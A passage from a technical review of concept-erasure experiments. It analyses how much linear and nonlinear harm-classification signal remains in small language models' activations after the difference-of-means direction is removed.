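where $d$ is the number of dimensions, $n$ the number of examples used to fit the edit, and $p$ the share of examples with the label. The error therefore grows as $d/n$. If the original signal is strong, its strength doesn't affect the error. They present this as an order-of-magnitude argument, and a classifier would usually achieve less than the gap allows because it has to learn the remaining direction from its own data.

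The face experiments fitted each edit on roughly 93,000 images in 768 dimensions. If a quarter of the images had the attribute, the formula's upper limit on linear AUROC would be about 0.56, which is close to the measured values.

In a language model with 4,096 dimensions, reducing the gap to half a standard deviation would take about 65,000 prompts, split equally between harmful and benign. With 200 prompts, the formula gives a gap of nine standard deviations, which is larger than the harm signal, so the approximation no longer applies. The formula is probably too pessimistic for ordinary projection, which doesn't whiten the activations and so gives less weight to noise in low-variance directions.

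### Erasing the harm direction

Llorente-Saguer applied ordinary projection to harm in four instruction-tuned models. For each extraction protocol, the test removed the difference of means from the activations, fitted a new soft-AUC direction on the same 200 prompts and measured its AUROC on the evaluation prompts. (This is separate from the earlier test, which removed one protocol's direction from another protocol's activations.)

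| Model | Max-pooled raw text, before | After | Last token in chat format, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.992 | 0.516 | 0.991 | 0.719 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0.985 | 0.540 | 0.988 | 0.802 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.989 | 0.657 | 0.999 | 0.813 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.983 | 0.680 | 0.994 | 0.788 |
| mean | 0.987 | 0.598 | 0.993 | 0.780 |

The last column is uncertain because a second table in the paper appears to report the same last-token test with different values for Llama (0.601) and Gemma (0.729). Those values would lower the mean from 0.780 to about 0.713. The discrepancy may arise because the soft-AUC search starts from the difference of means. That vector has almost no length after the removal, so rounding errors could determine where the search begins.

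#### Whether the harm signal is concentrated

Llorente-Saguer concludes that under each protocol the harm signal is concentrated along one direction rather than spread over many. The fall in AUROC is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because much of it follows from the LEACE theorem in either case. With two classes, the difference of means is always a single vector, and removing it equalises the means of the fitting prompts. Even if a model represented harm through 100 separate features, each with its own direction, the difference of means would be the sum of 100 shifts, and removing that one vector would equalise the means along all 100 directions.

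The choice of direction matters more than the number of directions removed. When Shah and colleagues removed the weight vector of a trained probe, a new probe did almost as well as the old one. A probe's weight vector usually points in a different direction from the difference between the class means, so removing it leaves some of that difference for a new probe to find. The two studies' results are therefore compatible, and the contrast between them isn't evidence that one set of models stores harm more compactly.

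The refitted directions could score above 0.5, even though the projection equalised the means of the harmful and benign fitting prompts, because soft-AUC is not a convex loss and the theorem doesn't cover it. Optimising it can produce a direction along which most harmful prompts score above most benign ones while a few harmful outliers score very low, which keeps the means equal. With 200 prompts and at least 896 dimensions, there are many such directions. Some may also work on new prompts, particularly because the evaluation set includes sources that were not in the fitting set and whose means the projection didn't equalise.

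Under max-pooling, the refitted directions had a mean AUROC of 0.598, no better than random directions, which scored 0.604 to 0.741 on the unedited activations of the same four models. This mean is therefore not good evidence that a harm signal remains. The results under the last-token protocol suggest that some linear signal does remain there, even at the lower mean of 0.713.

Using LEACE instead of projection wouldn't have changed how much information was left, since both edits remove the same vector, but it could have made the refit harder to interpret. With fewer prompts than dimensions, the fitted Fisher score reproduces the label of every fitting prompt exactly. LEACE would then shift each fitting prompt by exactly its class's share of the difference of means, but shift new prompts by amounts that depend on an overfitted classifier. The refitted direction would therefore have been fitted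 to activations unlike those in the evaluation set. LEACE needs either many more prompts or a regularised covariance matrix. The *LEACE* paper used about four million tokens to fit its edits to language models.

#### Nonlinear classifiers after erasure

Llorente-Saguer refitted only linear directions, so the low AUROCs don't show that harm is undetectable after the projection. Neural networks easily recovered erased labels for gender in word vectors and for attributes in images, but it is uncertain whether they could do the same for harm in a language model's activations.

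Another of Llorente-Saguer's results suggests that it might. In the middle layers of the Qwen2.5 models, angles separated the prompts much better than projections did. An angle isn't a linear function of the activation, because it ignores the activation's length. Those layers may contain information about harm that a difference of means doesn't capture, although a better linear classifier might capture it too.

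### Predicting what erasure will leave

The edit guarantees equal means, so for linear classifiers the main things to check in advance are the number of dimensions and the number of prompts. He and colleagues could also predict how much erasure would worsen linear classifiers for a label other than the erased one. Across the face attributes, a formula based on the unedited embeddings explained 92% to 96% of the variation in the main part of that effect. The formula does not predict how much of the erased label nonlinear classifiers will recover.

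That depends on how the classes differ apart from their means, and small differences can add up across dimensions. Suppose both classes have a mean of 0 in each of 100 independent directions, but the variance is 20% larger for harmful prompts. The difference would be hard to notice in any one direction, but an activation's squared length would separate the classes with an AUROC of about 0.82. With 1,000 such directions, the AUROC would be above 0.99.

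Most of the measures used to describe harmful and benign activations would miss a difference that remains after erasure. The d' along the difference of means and the signal-to-noise ratio both depend on the gap between the means, which erasure removes. Manifold capacity measures linear separability, and no linear boundary can separate the fitting prompts once their means are equal. Intrinsic dimension could help a little, because clouds with different dimensions have different distributions, but clouds with the same dimension can still differ in size and shape.

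The best candidate measures are therefore the difference between the two classes' covariance matrices and the MMD between the classes after LEACE. A researcher could calculate either for several layers and models, then check whether it predicts how well a neural network detects harm in the erased activations. The researcher would need to choose prompts carefully, because AdvBench's near-duplicates may make its activations less spread out than Alpaca's for reasons unrelated to harm, and that difference would affect both measures.

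Matched prompts like Schwarz's would avoid much of this problem, but 70 pairs are far too few to fit LEACE in thousands of dimensions. OR-Bench is much larger, but only 655 of its prompts are toxic, and the size of the smaller class limits the precision. The formula from He and colleagues gives a remaining gap of about 2.5 standard deviations in 4,096 dimensions. Reducing the activations to 50 dimensions first would lower the gap to less than 0.3, but might discard some of the harm signal.
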